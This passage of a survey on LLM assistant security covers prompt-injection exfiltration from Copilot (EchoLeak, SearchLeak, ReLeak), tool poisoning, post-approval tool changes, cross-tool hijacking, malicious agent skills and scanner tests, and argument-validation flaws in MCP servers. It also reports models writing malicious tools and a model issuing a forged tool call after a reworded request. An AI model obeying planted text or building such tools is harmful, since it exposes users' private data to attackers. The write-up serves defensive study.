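In December, GitHub (2025) went further and introduced Lockdown mode for public repositories. According to GitHub's documentation, the mode shows the assistant only issues, comments and other items written by people who have permission to change the code. It would have hidden the planted issue, but it would also hide bug reports from ordinary users, which maintainers often want help with. The same release let users enable only the tools they need, and its filter for cleaning retrieved content was on by default.

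Lockdown mode itself had a code flaw, CVE-2026-48529. When several people used one copy of the server over the web, it checked repository permissions with the first person's credentials and applied the results to everyone. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that the server could then wrongly treat an outsider's text as safe and pass it to the model. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 6.0 and lists versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 as affected.

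### EchoLeak, and how an image can carry data out

Some applications can leak private data even without a text-publishing tool like the GitHub assistant's, because displaying the model's answer may send a request to an outside server.

An attacker can steal private data by getting a model to include an image in its answer, with the data written into the image's address after the server name. The user's browser requests the image automatically when it displays the answer, which sends the full address, including the data, to the server. The address doesn't need to lead to a real image, because the attacker only needs to read the server's log of requests. Link previews can leak data in a similar way when an application automatically visits a link to show the user what is there.

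*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes a way to steal private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for companies' employees. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches an employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's context before the model answers. Ravia's team at Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, found that an attacker outside the company could use this process to steal the employee's data by sending one email.

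The researchers wrote the email to match many common workplace topics. It stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about one of them and Copilot retrieved it. The email got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. It contained instructions for the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context, which could include the conversation so far, internal documents and anything else Copilot had retrieved.

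The data leaked through an image in Copilot's answer. Microsoft had two defences against this. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed links written in certain ways. The web page also had a content security policy, which lists the domains from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other URLs on request was. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams passed the request, including the data, to the attacker's server.

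The policy allowed requests to Microsoft's own domains, which Microsoft had good reason to trust. It checked only where the browser sent its request, so it could not control what the Teams service did next.

EchoLeak is called a "zero-click" attack because the victim did not have to click anything. The attack still required the victim to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, which is a normal way to use Copilot.

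Aim Labs reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft completed the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the details came out in June. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3. Customers did not have to install anything, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, but Ravia says no setting would have protected them before the fix.

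Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Outsiders cannot verify this, but it is better evidence than an absence of complaints, because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and can examine its records.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the attack it describes the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system. That seems too strong, since Willison lists 14 earlier reports of similar leaks, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023 and including Slack, Google Bard and Amazon Q. Ravia makes the narrower and more plausible claim that earlier attacks needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source, or could extract only limited data.

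### More ways out of Copilot in 2026

Willison observes that vendors usually fix such leaks by blocking the route by which data leaves. This can be quick and effective, but the model remains just as likely to follow planted text, and researchers have kept finding other ways to get data out of Copilot.

*SearchLeak*, published by the security company Varonis in June 2026, describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that began when an employee clicked a link. The link led to a real Microsoft address, so link filters were unlikely to flag it, according to The Next Web. It also contained a search query, which Copilot treated as a prompt, so the attacker's text arrived through the link instead of through a retrieved document. The attack could expose emails, calendar entries, company files and one-time login codes.

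Varonis got the data out by combining a timing flaw in how the page displayed answers with an SSRF flaw in Bing, Microsoft's search engine. As TechRadar explains, the Bing flaw made the content security policy ineffective. Bing contacted the attacker's server the way Teams had in EchoLeak.

Microsoft rated the vulnerability, CVE-2026-42824, as critical. Its CVSS score was only 6.5, though the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Both scores are lower than EchoLeak's 9.3, probably in part because the attack requires a click. Microsoft fixed the Copilot vulnerability on its own servers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), an alert from Thailand's national computer security team, mentions no reports of exploitation.

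The team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, found three more routes, which it named ReLeak. All three began with an email and needed no click. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* reports that Microsoft has fixed them and that the researchers found no sign of real attacks. The routes differ mainly in which component contacted the attacker's server:

| Attack on Copilot | How the attacker's text arrived | How the data left |
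|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Teams fetched an image |
| SearchLeak | Link that the user clicked | Bing fetched an address |
| ReLeak, first route | Email | Teams fetched an image |
| ReLeak, second route | Email | A background service followed a link in a saved document |
| ReLeak, third route | Email | Copilot's code interpreter |

The second ReLeak route would be particularly hard to spot by reading Copilot's answers. Copilot created a document containing a link and saved it to the company's storage, which looks like an internal operation. A Microsoft service that inspects new files then opened the link. An application that asks for approval only before sending data to outsiders might not ask before saving a file, because the inspection service makes the outside request later.

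Other companies' products have leaked data in similar ways. In *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, the security company PromptArmor describes a zero-click theft of work tickets and internal documents through Rovo, an assistant from the software company Atlassian. PromptArmor says the attack bypassed a setting that lets organisations control Rovo's web searches. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that data could leave ChatGPT through a preview of generated web code, which could open a window outside the restrictions of Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that OpenAI created to limit such leaks. OpenAI has fixed the flaw, according to TechRadar.

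## Malicious plugins and tools

In the thefts from GitHub and Copilot, the attacker only had to put text where an assistant would read it. An attacker can also write a tool and wait for people to install it. The attacker then controls both the tool's metadata, which the model reads, and its code, which a computer runs, and either can do harm on its own.

### Descriptions that steer other tasks

The orchestrator normally shows the model the metadata of all installed tools together, because the model has to choose among them. Each tool's author can therefore put text in front of the model even in conversations that have nothing to do with the tool. In tool poisoning, an attacker uses that text to give the model instructions.

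Suppose the user of the trade-fair assistant adds a currency converter whose description includes an instruction to send all outgoing email to a new address for checking. The user then asks for an unrelated email to Anna. The model reads the converter's description along with the email tool's, and if it follows the instruction, the email goes to the attacker. The log contains no call to the converter because it never ran, and an inspection of its code would find nothing wrong.

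This is close to indirect prompt injection, but the attacker doesn't have to wait for a search result or an incoming message to bring the text into the context, because the tool's description is there at the start of every session. A user who chose the tool from a one-line summary on a marketplace may never have seen the full description.

Reviewers cannot identify malicious tools simply by searching descriptions for commands. *Les Dissonances*, a paper by Li, Cui and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, found phrases such as "ALWAYS USE THIS" in the descriptions of popular, honest tools. Developers include these phrases because models sometimes overlook the right tool.

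### Tools that change after approval

Even if a user reads a tool's description before approving it, the tool can change later while the approval stays in place. This substitution after approval is sometimes called a "rug pull".

LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, lets a toolkit fetch its tools' names and descriptions from a remote server at startup, which saves work for services with many functions. An earlier version of *Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao and Cui, 2025) describes a test tool that offered to tidy up place names for Yelp restaurant searches. Models usually ignored the tool when it had its published description. At startup, the tool replaced that text with a description from the researchers' server containing an instruction to use the tool before every Yelp search, and the model then did so. A reviewer of the published package would have seen only the harmless description.

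A tool's code can also change. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an unofficial MCP server for sending email, had worked normally for 15 versions before a new version began secretly copying every message to the server's developer. If a tool runs on its developer's server, the developer can make such a change without publishing a new version.

A tool can become malicious after someone else takes control of it. Agent skills are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that tell an assistant such as Claude Code or OpenClaw how to do a particular job. Several marketplaces list skills but leave the files in their authors' GitHub repositories. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 listed skills whose files were in seven abandoned repositories that an attacker could take over. One skill had more than 1,000 recorded installations.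 An attacker who took over a repository would inherit its marketplace listings and their reputation. An application can detect changed files or descriptions by pinning the ones that the user approved, but this does not reveal changes to code that runs on the developer's server.

### Winning the model's choice

When two tools offer the same service, the model chooses between them largely by their descriptions. Li, Cui and colleagues gave an agent a standard Google search tool and a rival whose description stressed fast responses. The agent's model, Qwen2.5, picked the rival for all 30 test questions.

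They then automated the method with a program that finds the description a model picks most often, has another model rewrite it to emphasise qualities such as efficiency, and keeps the versions that win. The researchers tried the rewritten descriptions against 18 tools on four models, and in most pairings the model chose the rewritten one more than half the time. However, GPT-4o-mini never chose it over You Search or Jina Search, whose own descriptions already contained wording that models favour. Llama 3.1 tended to call whichever tool came first in the list, so its many results near 50% are weak evidence of the wording's effect.

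An honest developer might also tune a tool's description this way to attract more use, so the practice is hard to forbid. It becomes an attack when the selected tool steals or falsifies something.

### Tools that attach themselves to other tools

An attacker may do better by offering a tool that appears to help a popular tool than by competing with it. Li, Cui and colleagues call these attacks cross-tool harvesting and polluting (XTHP). The attacker describes the hostile tool as preparing another tool's input or checking its output, so the model calls the two together.

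Their main example uses LangChain's YouTube search tool, which expects its input as a comma-separated list containing the search words and the maximum number of results. The researchers wrote a companion tool that offers to prepare this list. The attack then runs as follows:

1. A user asks for popular videos about a presidential candidate.
2. The model sees that the search tool needs a particular format and calls the companion first.
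3. The companion passes the search words to the attacker's server, which returns a correctly formatted list with the words changed to look for a scandal.
4. The model gives this list to the real search tool, which finds real videos on a subject the user did not ask about.

No call fails, and the results do come from YouTube. The attacker's server can also not tamper with any other searches, so a tester who tries a few ordinary topics would notice nothing wrong.

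A companion can also act after its target. One test tool, presented as a validator of financial data, raised every share price by 10%. In another test, a companion changed Netflix's stock symbol to Nike's, which could lead a trading agent to place the wrong order.

A malicious tool can harvest data through its arguments. In LangChain and LlamaIndex, another popular framework, one tool may have no direct access to another's results. But those results are in the model's context, and the model will copy them into an argument if the tool's schema calls for them. The researchers built a tool that was described as checking a location before an airport search and had an argument for the user's current address. If the address was anywhere in the model's context, the model supplied it.

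An agent may call a tool even when the model doesn't need it. GPT-4o-mini knew the stock symbols of public companies and could use a Yahoo Finance tool correctly on its own, but the agent still called a symbol lookup tool when the researchers added one.

### The Chord tests

Li, Cui and colleagues built a program called Chord to find out how many tools are vulnerable to this. They collected 281 tools from the public repositories of LangChain and LlamaIndex and set up 66 of them, leaving out those that required payment or a complicated environment.

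GPT-4o wrote malicious tools to run before and after each of the 66 target tools. An agent then carried out five tasks with a malicious tool in each position. If the agent called the malicious tool in fewer than three of the five tasks, Chord could rewrite the tool's description and try again. Separate rounds tested whether the malicious tools could obtain data and whether they could falsify it.

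| What a companion achieved at least once | LangChain (of 37) | LlamaIndex (of 29) | All (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model called it next to the target (hijacking) | 27 | 23 | 50 (76%) |
| It received data connected with the target (harvesting) | 27 | 21 | 48 (73%) |
| It altered the target's input or output (polluting) | 22 | 23 | 45 (68%) |

The paper's introduction describes the harvesting and polluting rates as shares of the hijacked tools, but its results count them out of all 66.

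A tool counted as affected if an attack succeeded in just one of five rounds, which is a low threshold. This made little difference for hijacking, because at least half of the affected LangChain tools were hijacked in all five rounds when the companion acted first, and in three of five when it acted second. Polluting was less reliable, succeeding in two or more of the five rounds for half of the affected tools.

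The researchers call the 66 tools "vulnerable", which is slightly misleading, since most of them probably have no flaw beyond an awkward input format. The tests also begin with the malicious companion tool already installed. That is plausible because LangChain's documentation recommends importing whole toolkits, where an extra tool could easily go unnoticed, but the 76% does not measure how often this happens.

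Hijacking rates varied widely by model. With the companions written for the LangChain tests, 75.2% of hijacking attempts before the target and 42.4% of those after it succeeded against GPT-4o. The rates were 57.9% and 21.3% for GPT-OSS-120B, and 25.9% and 13.5% for Llama 4 Scout. Li, Cui and colleagues suspect that better reasoning makes a model easier to hijack, because the model has to understand why the companion might be useful. Llama 4 Scout often misread the order of the steps or produced invalid calls. However, three models are too few to establish a trend, and all of them date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models' resistance to injected instructions may not help much, because the companions' descriptions read like ordinary documentation.

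### Why existing defences did little

The researchers picked ten of the hijacked tools at random and repeated the attacks with four defences. Without any defence, hijacking succeeded in 77.8% of attempts before the target and 73.3% after it.

Spotlighting, which puts markers around tool output so that the model treats it as data, gave rates of 60.5% and 79.0%. A classifier that looks for injected instructions in tool output gave 76.9% and 75.9%. A filter that removes tools the task doesn't need did best overall, with 67.4% and 56.5%. The fourth defence, AirGap, gives a tool only the data that the task requires, so harvesting is the fairer test of it. The harvesting rate rose from 49.4% to 54.9% before the target and fell from 45.8% to 43.8% after it.

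Each of these rates comes from about 50 attempts or fewer, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit, but none of the four defenses came close to stopping the attack. Spotlighting and the classifier deal with tool output, but the attacker gains control through a description, and the companion's output looks like the data the task calls for. AirGap has trouble because an address does seem relevant to a tool that checks locations.

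IsolateGPT, a system that runs each tool in its own compartment, did not prevent the attack either. The researchers added a tool whose stated purpose was to add tax and tips to the fares from a ride-hailing service, and the planner included it in all ten runs. IsolateGPT asks the user before one tool sees another's data, so an attentive user could still refuse, but the request would look reasonable.

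### From ChatGPT plugins to code on the user's computer

OpenAI ran into several of these problems after it opened ChatGPT to third-party plugins in March 2023. In May, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page read through one plugin could make ChatGPT fetch the user's email through another. Salt Labs, a security research team, found flaws in how users signed in to plugins. In one, ChatGPT did not check that the person completing a plugin's installation had started it, so an attacker could send a user a link that connected the user's account to a plugin with the attacker's credentials. OpenAI fixed that flaw, and in 2024 it replaced plugins with custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users configure for a particular purpose.

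Later platforms added approval prompts for individual calls, but many also moved the code to the user's computer, where malicious code is considerably more dangerous. ChatGPT's plugins ran on their developers' servers and could misuse only what ChatGPT sent them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that a skill runs on the user's computer with the user's full permissions. Many MCP servers do too.

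*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines what such code can do and whether scanners detect it. A tool on the user's machine does not automatically have access to the conversation, but it can usually open the files where the assistant stores its memory, reference documents and the user's passwords. The paper defines 13 malicious behaviours, including sending files to an attacker, deleting records, encrypting data and monopolising the graphics processor.

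They had language models write functions for each behaviour, ran every function in a controlled environment, and kept those that worked and were not too similar to earlier ones. This gave 1,300 standalone malicious tools. They then inserted functions from this set into 5,727 real tools from public directories, at points where the added code would always run. In all 130 cases they checked by hand, the tool still did its advertised job. Despite their safety training, the commercial models GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro all produced working malicious tools, at an average cost of 1.3 to 3.3 US cents each.

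### How well scanners found the malicious code

Hu and colleagues tested six scanners on both sets, and on 1,147 repositories of real tools that they took to be harmless. VirusTotal combines the results of many antivirus engines. Bandit and Semgrep look for risky patterns in source code. The other three are products for checking AI tools. Adding up the paper's results across behaviours and categories gives these approximate totals:

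| Scanner | Standalone malicious tools missed | Altered real tools missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | over 99% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Flagged by any of the six | 26% | 8% | 66% |

Bandit appears to succeed with altered tools largely because it tends to flag real tools of any kind. The paper reports a combined accuracy of 81.4% for the six scanners. Most of the test items were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored higher, at about 86%.

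Cisco's scanner looks more useful than its totals suggest. Among the standalone tools, it raised very few false alarms and missed only 1% to 7% of tools that sent data to an attacker, misused a stolen key or downloaded a program. It missed over 90% of every other kind of malicious tool.

Some of the misses are hard to blame on the scanners because the malicious code does things that legitimate tools often do, such as adding a row to a database or deleting a log file. It is malicious only because the user did not ask for it and the tool's description does not mention it. Hu and colleagues reasonably suggest that scanners should compare what a tool does with what its description says it does. If the tool runs on a remote server, however, the scanner has no code to compare with the description.

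### Vulnerable, suspicious and malicious skills

Studies of skill marketplaces have reported alarming percentages, partly because they count different things. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone could exploit, though its author may be honest. A suspicious skill has set off a scanner. Researchers need evidence that a skill was built to do harm before they can call it malicious, and they usually get it by running the skill or reading it closely.

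An early analysis cited by Holzbauer and colleagues found vulnerabilities in 26.1% of 31,132 skills, but Liu and colleagues observe that it could not separate attacks from mistakes. In March 2026, the marketplaces' own scanners classed 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, compared with 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory.

Liu and colleagues did the most to check whether suspicious skills were actually malicious. They collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026 and searched them for 14 patterns associated with attacks, using a language model to help read the written instructions. This flagged 4,287 skills (4.4%). They ran each flagged skill in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and recorded what it did. Two researchers then reviewed by hand all 762 skills that showed at least one warning sign.

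The researchers confirmed 157 malicious skills, which is 0.16% of the collection and fewer than one in 25 of those flagged. A single actor produced 54.1% of them, mostly by using a template to imitate known brands. The malicious skills tended either to use code to steal passwords and keys or to use written instructions to manipulate the assistant. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

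The true number of malicious skills was probably higher. Liu and colleagues did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and they limited each run to 60 seconds, so they would have missed code that waited longer. They also left out MCP servers, so the 0.16% is not an estimate for tools in general.

Holzbauer and colleagues tried another way to reduce false alarms, comparing each flagged skill with the surrounding GitHub project. They reasoned that a skill for managing servers has good reason to run commands if it belongs to a server-management project. Of 2,887 flagged skill-repository pairs, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The comparison helps decide what to inspect first, but it is weaker evidence than running the skill, since an attacker can write a project to match the skill.

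### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub seems to have had a worse problem, at least early on. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report of more than 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry. Those figures imply a total of about 4,000 skills, so they must describe ClawHub when it was small. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports 65,175 listings by June 2026, so the 20% should not be applied to the later registry.

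Other researchers have confirmed smaller numbers by hand. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills in an older copy of ClawHub. That count includes copies uploaded under new names, but the researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged. *MalSkills* (2026) reports that 400 of 620 flagged skills from seven registries were confirmed as malicious. Of these, 262 were on ClawHub, Skills.sh and Skills Directory, which all say they run security checks. The studies may have counted some of the same skills, so these totals cannot be added together.

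Most of the attacks are not very sophisticated. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 of 703 malicious skills (86.3%) told the user or the assistant to install a fake prerequisite before starting the task. They mostly delivered conventional malware. The assistant makes the request more believable because many tasks normally involve installing a missing component. A few skills used an attack more specific to AI, rewriting the assistant's goals or identity so that the change would last into later sessions.

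Whether a tool is malicious is sometimes a matter of judgement. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports that 83% of the detections that received a verdict were malicious, or 89% if security-testing tools are counted. Security-testing tools can attack computers, but people may install them for that purpose. The study also found 82 skills that hid their attack inside something useful, which would be the hardest for users to spot.

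### What a marketplace's warnings are worth

ClawHub displays the results of three scanners, which disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. Xiong and Zhang had two security specialists judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Each scanner had caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of the skills that the specialists thought needed review. Those included skills with privacy or financial risks as well as malicious ones. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry.

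Some of the disagreement is reasonable because the scanners look for different things. SkillSpector examines a skill's instructions and permissions, and according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), its warnings often indicate how much damage the skill could do if something went wrong. An antivirus engine could correctly find no malware in the same skill. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) therefore measures harmful intent and dangerous capability separately. A user deciding whether to install a skill needs to know both, which a single label of "safe" or "suspicious" doesn't show.

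Other users' opinions are of little help so far. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment.

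## Tools that fail to check the model's arguments

Marketplace scanners try to detect malicious tools, but a tool by an honest author can be just as dangerous if it acts on any argument the model sends. An argument schema can reject text where the tool expects a number, but many dangerous arguments fit the schema.

### Why a valid string can be unsafe

A schema may define a file path, a web address and a database query all as strings (ordinary text), but each needs a different check.

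Suppose the trade-fair assistant's file reader should open only files in a notes folder. The path it receives may lead back out of that folder or name a symbolic link, a file that points elsewhere on the disk. The tool has to work out where the path finally leads and confirm that the destination is inside the folder. Searching the path for suspicious characters is unreliable because the same location can be written in many ways.

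A tool that receives a web address has to check which machine it would contact, not just the domain name, because an ordinary-looking name can lead to a machine inside a company's private network.

Parameterised queries protect a tool that inserts a value, such as a customer's name, into a fixed database query, but they don't help a tool that accepts whole queries from the model. Such a tool needs strict rules on which queries it will run, and preferably a database account that can read only the tables the task requires.

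A server can fail to check arguments properly even when it has a component dedicated to checking. The security company Akamai reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and found vulnerabilities in three (*One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern*). One was an SQL injection flaw (CVE-2025-66335) in the server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data. The server had a security manager that was supposed to validate every query before execution.

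### A tool call does not prove intent

It is unsafe to skip checking a tool's arguments on the assumption that the model has already judged them to be sensible, because an attacker may have written them. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack. The attacker writes text in the format that the orchestrator recognises as a tool call, fills in the arguments, and asks the model to repeat it. If the model does so, the orchestrator may treat the text as a real call and run the tool.

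The researchers reproduced this on six orchestrators: LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework, Google's Agent Development Kit, AutoGen, Strands and CrewAI. They published a transcript for LangGraph with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The model refused at first but issued the tool call after the request was reworded. LangGraph immediately ran the tool with the attacker's exact arguments. The model then refused again, although the tool had already run.

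The tools in that demonstration only returned a fixed list, and a newer model might well refuse more firmly. The result still matters for anyone writing a tool, because the orchestrator could not distinguish a call the model had chosen to make from one it had copied, and the attacker's arguments fitted the schema. Ananto and colleagues conclude that a tool should treat every argument as if an attacker had written it. They reported the missing pre-execution check to LangGraph's maintainers.

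### How ToFu tests a tool against its own description

The same paper presents ToFu, a program that searches for tools with missing checks. Conventional fuzzers usually detect a bug only when a program crashes or breaks an explicit rule about memory. A file reader that opens a password file outside its permitted folder does neither. It returns the contents and reports success, so a tester who looks only for crashes would miss the flaw.

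To recognise such a failure, ToFu needs to know what the tool was supposed to do. Tools for LLMs have an unusual advantage here, because their developers have already described each one in plain language for the model. ToFu uses that description as follows:

1. It collects the tool's metadata.
2. GPT-4.1 reads it and picks suitable checks from a library of 74, most of them based on a public list of common software weaknesses. For some checks, it also specifies whether the tool ought to reject a hostile input or may return a harmless default, such as an empty list.
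3. GPT-4.1 writes the first test inputs, which fit the schema. ToFu then runs the tool repeatedly, altering the inputs and favouring changes that reach new parts of the code.
4. The checks, which are ordinary code, decide whether the tool has done something wrong. The language model has no say in this.

ToFu can monitor Python servers from the inside and record which files they open, which addresses they contact and which commands they run. It cannot do this for JavaScript servers, so for those it mostly checks whether the tool accepted a hostile input without an error.

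One JavaScript tool that failed takes screenshots of web pages. Its description specifies "The URL of the webpage to screenshot", but the code checked only that the argument was a URL, and URLs can also refer to files on the local disk. When ToFu supplied the URL of a local file, the tool returned a picture of the file and reported success. The researchers repeated the call by hand and found that the tool would also show the contents of folders. The schema did not exclude local files, and only the word "webpage" indicated that the tool should have refused them.

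### What ToFu found in 273 servers

Ananto and colleagues began with a public collection of 13,875 MCP records. They kept projects in Python or JavaScript with at least ten GitHub stars and at least one recognisable tool, which left 1,404. Most of these did not install or run properly, often because they needed an account or another service. The final sample was 273 servers on which at least one tool call succeeded.

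ToFu reported 508 possible bugs. After reproducing them and reading the code, the researchers rejected 103 as not vulnerable and removed 152 duplicates. The remaining 253 bugs affected 343 tools on 118 servers.

These three numbers measure different things. A bug is one mistake in a server's code, and several tools can depend on the same faulty code, so there are more affected tools than bugs. In a server for the content-management system Directus, for example, a single bug accounted for seven reports. The 118 servers, 43% of the sample, each had at least one confirmed bug of any severity.

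The 343 tools with bugs are about 10% of the 3,405 tools that the 273 servers list. However, ToFu could run only some of those tools. It ran about 1,500 in each of three later repeat runs, which suggests that closer to a fifth of the tools it tested had a bug.

| Type of bug | What the tool does wrong | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | Returns dangerous input unchanged, which a browser might then run as code | 115 |
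| Path traversal | Reads or writes files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Log injection | Lets an argument forge entries in the server's log | 58 |
| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | Contacts an address it should refuse | 7 |
| Data exfiltration | Sends out data that it should keep private | 5 |
| Command injection | Lets an argument run operating-system commands | 3 |
| Leftover temporary file | Fails to delete a file after use | 1 |

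Reflected output and log injection account for 173 of the bugs (68%), and both are usually less serious than the others. Reflected output does little harm unless something displays it as a web page, and a forged log entry mainly misleads whoever reads the log. They may be so common partly because ToFu checks every tool for them, whatever GPT-4.1 selects. The 74 bugs involving paths, SSRF or commands are a better guide to how often an attacker could do direct damage.

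During the tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace on the researchers' machine, another closed terminal sessions that did not belong to it, and a third started processes without limit.

### What ToFu misses

GPT-4.1 does not always pick the right checks. When the researchers switched on all 74 checks for every tool, they found 13 real bugs that ToFu had missed. Five were SSRF bugs in one WordPress server written in JavaScript, which ToFu missed because GPT-4.1 had chosen an SSRF check that works only in Python programs. Leaving every check on is not a good solution, because over 90% of the reports were false on the tools that only this setting flagged.

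ToFu also tests one call at a time, so it would miss a chain in which one call saves a harmful file and another runs it, as in Wu and colleagues' patch example. It cannot test code it cannot reach, such as most of a Google Workspace server, because the researchers had no account for it. Among the servers that other scanners flagged and ToFu did not, about 63% failed to start, hung, or rejected every input before their main code ran.

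The results also depend on chance. The three repeat runs found between 427 and 436 possible bugs each, but only 342 appeared in all three. A developer who runs ToFu once for a minute per tool and finds nothing should therefore run it again.

The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 5, an ordinary language model, to review each tool once. It flagged 119 of the 273 servers, one more than ToFu, but only 71 servers were flagged by both. The researchers had confirmed ToFu's bugs by hand, whereas Sonnet's count is based only on its own output.

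### Other attempts to count the flaws

Other researchers have looked for similar flaws elsewhere. VIPER-MCP, another research program, starts from source code. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested servers on the public internet. Two studies used previously reported flaws. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected 53, and *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) compiled 24 from CVE records.

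| Work | Sample | Main count | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ananto and colleagues (ToFu) | 273 open-source servers that ran in a test environment | 253 confirmed bugs | Flaws behind a login or spread over several calls |
| VIPER-MCP | Source code of 39,884 GitHub repositories | Paths from an argument to a dangerous operation | Other types of flaw, or how a running server is set up |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | 68 reportable vulnerabilities | Flaws in servers that run on users' own computers |
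| Shi and colleagues | 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 servers | 43 in which unchecked input reaches a dangerous operation | What share of servers is vulnerable |
| He and colleagues | 24 CVE records for servers, clients and development kits | 18 caused by poor input validation | What share is vulnerable, or flaws that never received a CVE identifier |

Ananto and colleagues describe VIPER-MCP, which works in two stages. It first traces arguments through a server's code to find paths that end in a command, a network request or a file operation. Then a language-model agent rewrites prompts until a hostile value follows one of these paths in a running copy of the server. On ToFu's 273 servers, the first stage flagged 48 and the second confirmed exploits in 11.

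The other 37 of the 48 were not necessarily safe. In the Directus server, VIPER-MCP found the path that ToFu reported as SSRF, but its agent tried only a harmless public address and so did not confirm the flaw. The programs also use different criteria for a flaw. VIPER-MCP recorded an exploit when its agent used a tool that runs AppleScript, Apple's automation language, to execute a system command. ToFu ran the same tool more than 2,000 times and raised no alert, because the tool is meant to run the scripts it receives. Raising no alert seems right in a search for code flaws. The tool could still be very dangerous alongside another that reads strangers' text, but a stricter check on its argument would not solve that.

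Padilla, an independent researcher, searched eleven sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 live servers and tested 414 of them. His findings include SQL injection, path traversal and SSRF. The evidence varies in strength. For one SSRF finding, he sent the server an address that cloud machines use to get their settings and access keys, and the response took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to contact the address, but it does not show that an attacker could have obtained a key. Only 19 of the 68 advisories were public when he wrote, so outsiders could not yet check the other 49.

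He also found that 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, a standard way of granting access to an account. Some of those servers may have used another form of login or offered only public information. But if a server has no login, an attacker can send it arguments directly, without needing to influence a model.

The studies of reported flaws are small, and their counts depend heavily on how the researchers filtered their search results. Shi and colleagues searched the US National Vulnerability Database for "MCP" in February 2026, got 116 records, and judged 35 to be about open-source MCP servers. They found another 18 vulnerabilities in the discussion pages of popular projects. A similar search by He and colleagues, covering CVE records up to the same month, returned 119, but they kept only 24, of which 11 concerned servers. Many of the discarded records used "MCP" for something unrelated,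 such as computer hardware.

The smaller dataset has no category for SSRF, although Shi and colleagues discuss an SSRF flaw in the Markdownify server that already had a CVE identifier from 2025. In their paper, He and colleagues describe their dataset as a starting point and do not claim that it is complete. They report that 87.5% of its entries are critical or high in severity, which probably reflects which flaws people report as much as it reflects MCP software in general. They label the three flaws in Anthropic's Git server as critical, although the advisory scores correspond to high severity.

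Even so, the usual cause was the same in both studies. In 18 of the 24 CVE records (75%) and 43 of the 53 reported vulnerabilities (81%), a program passed on input that it should have checked. ToFu's much larger share of minor bugs is consistent with the CVE records, since people rarely request a CVE identifier for a bug as minor as a forged log entry.

### Request forgery at Google and JPMorgan

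SSRF made up only seven of ToFu's bugs, but it has affected some well-known organisations. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) describes five cases reported by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, at Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Each organisation had a server that built a web request from an address, or part of one, without properly checking where the request would go. The flaw did not come from a single piece of code that they all shared.

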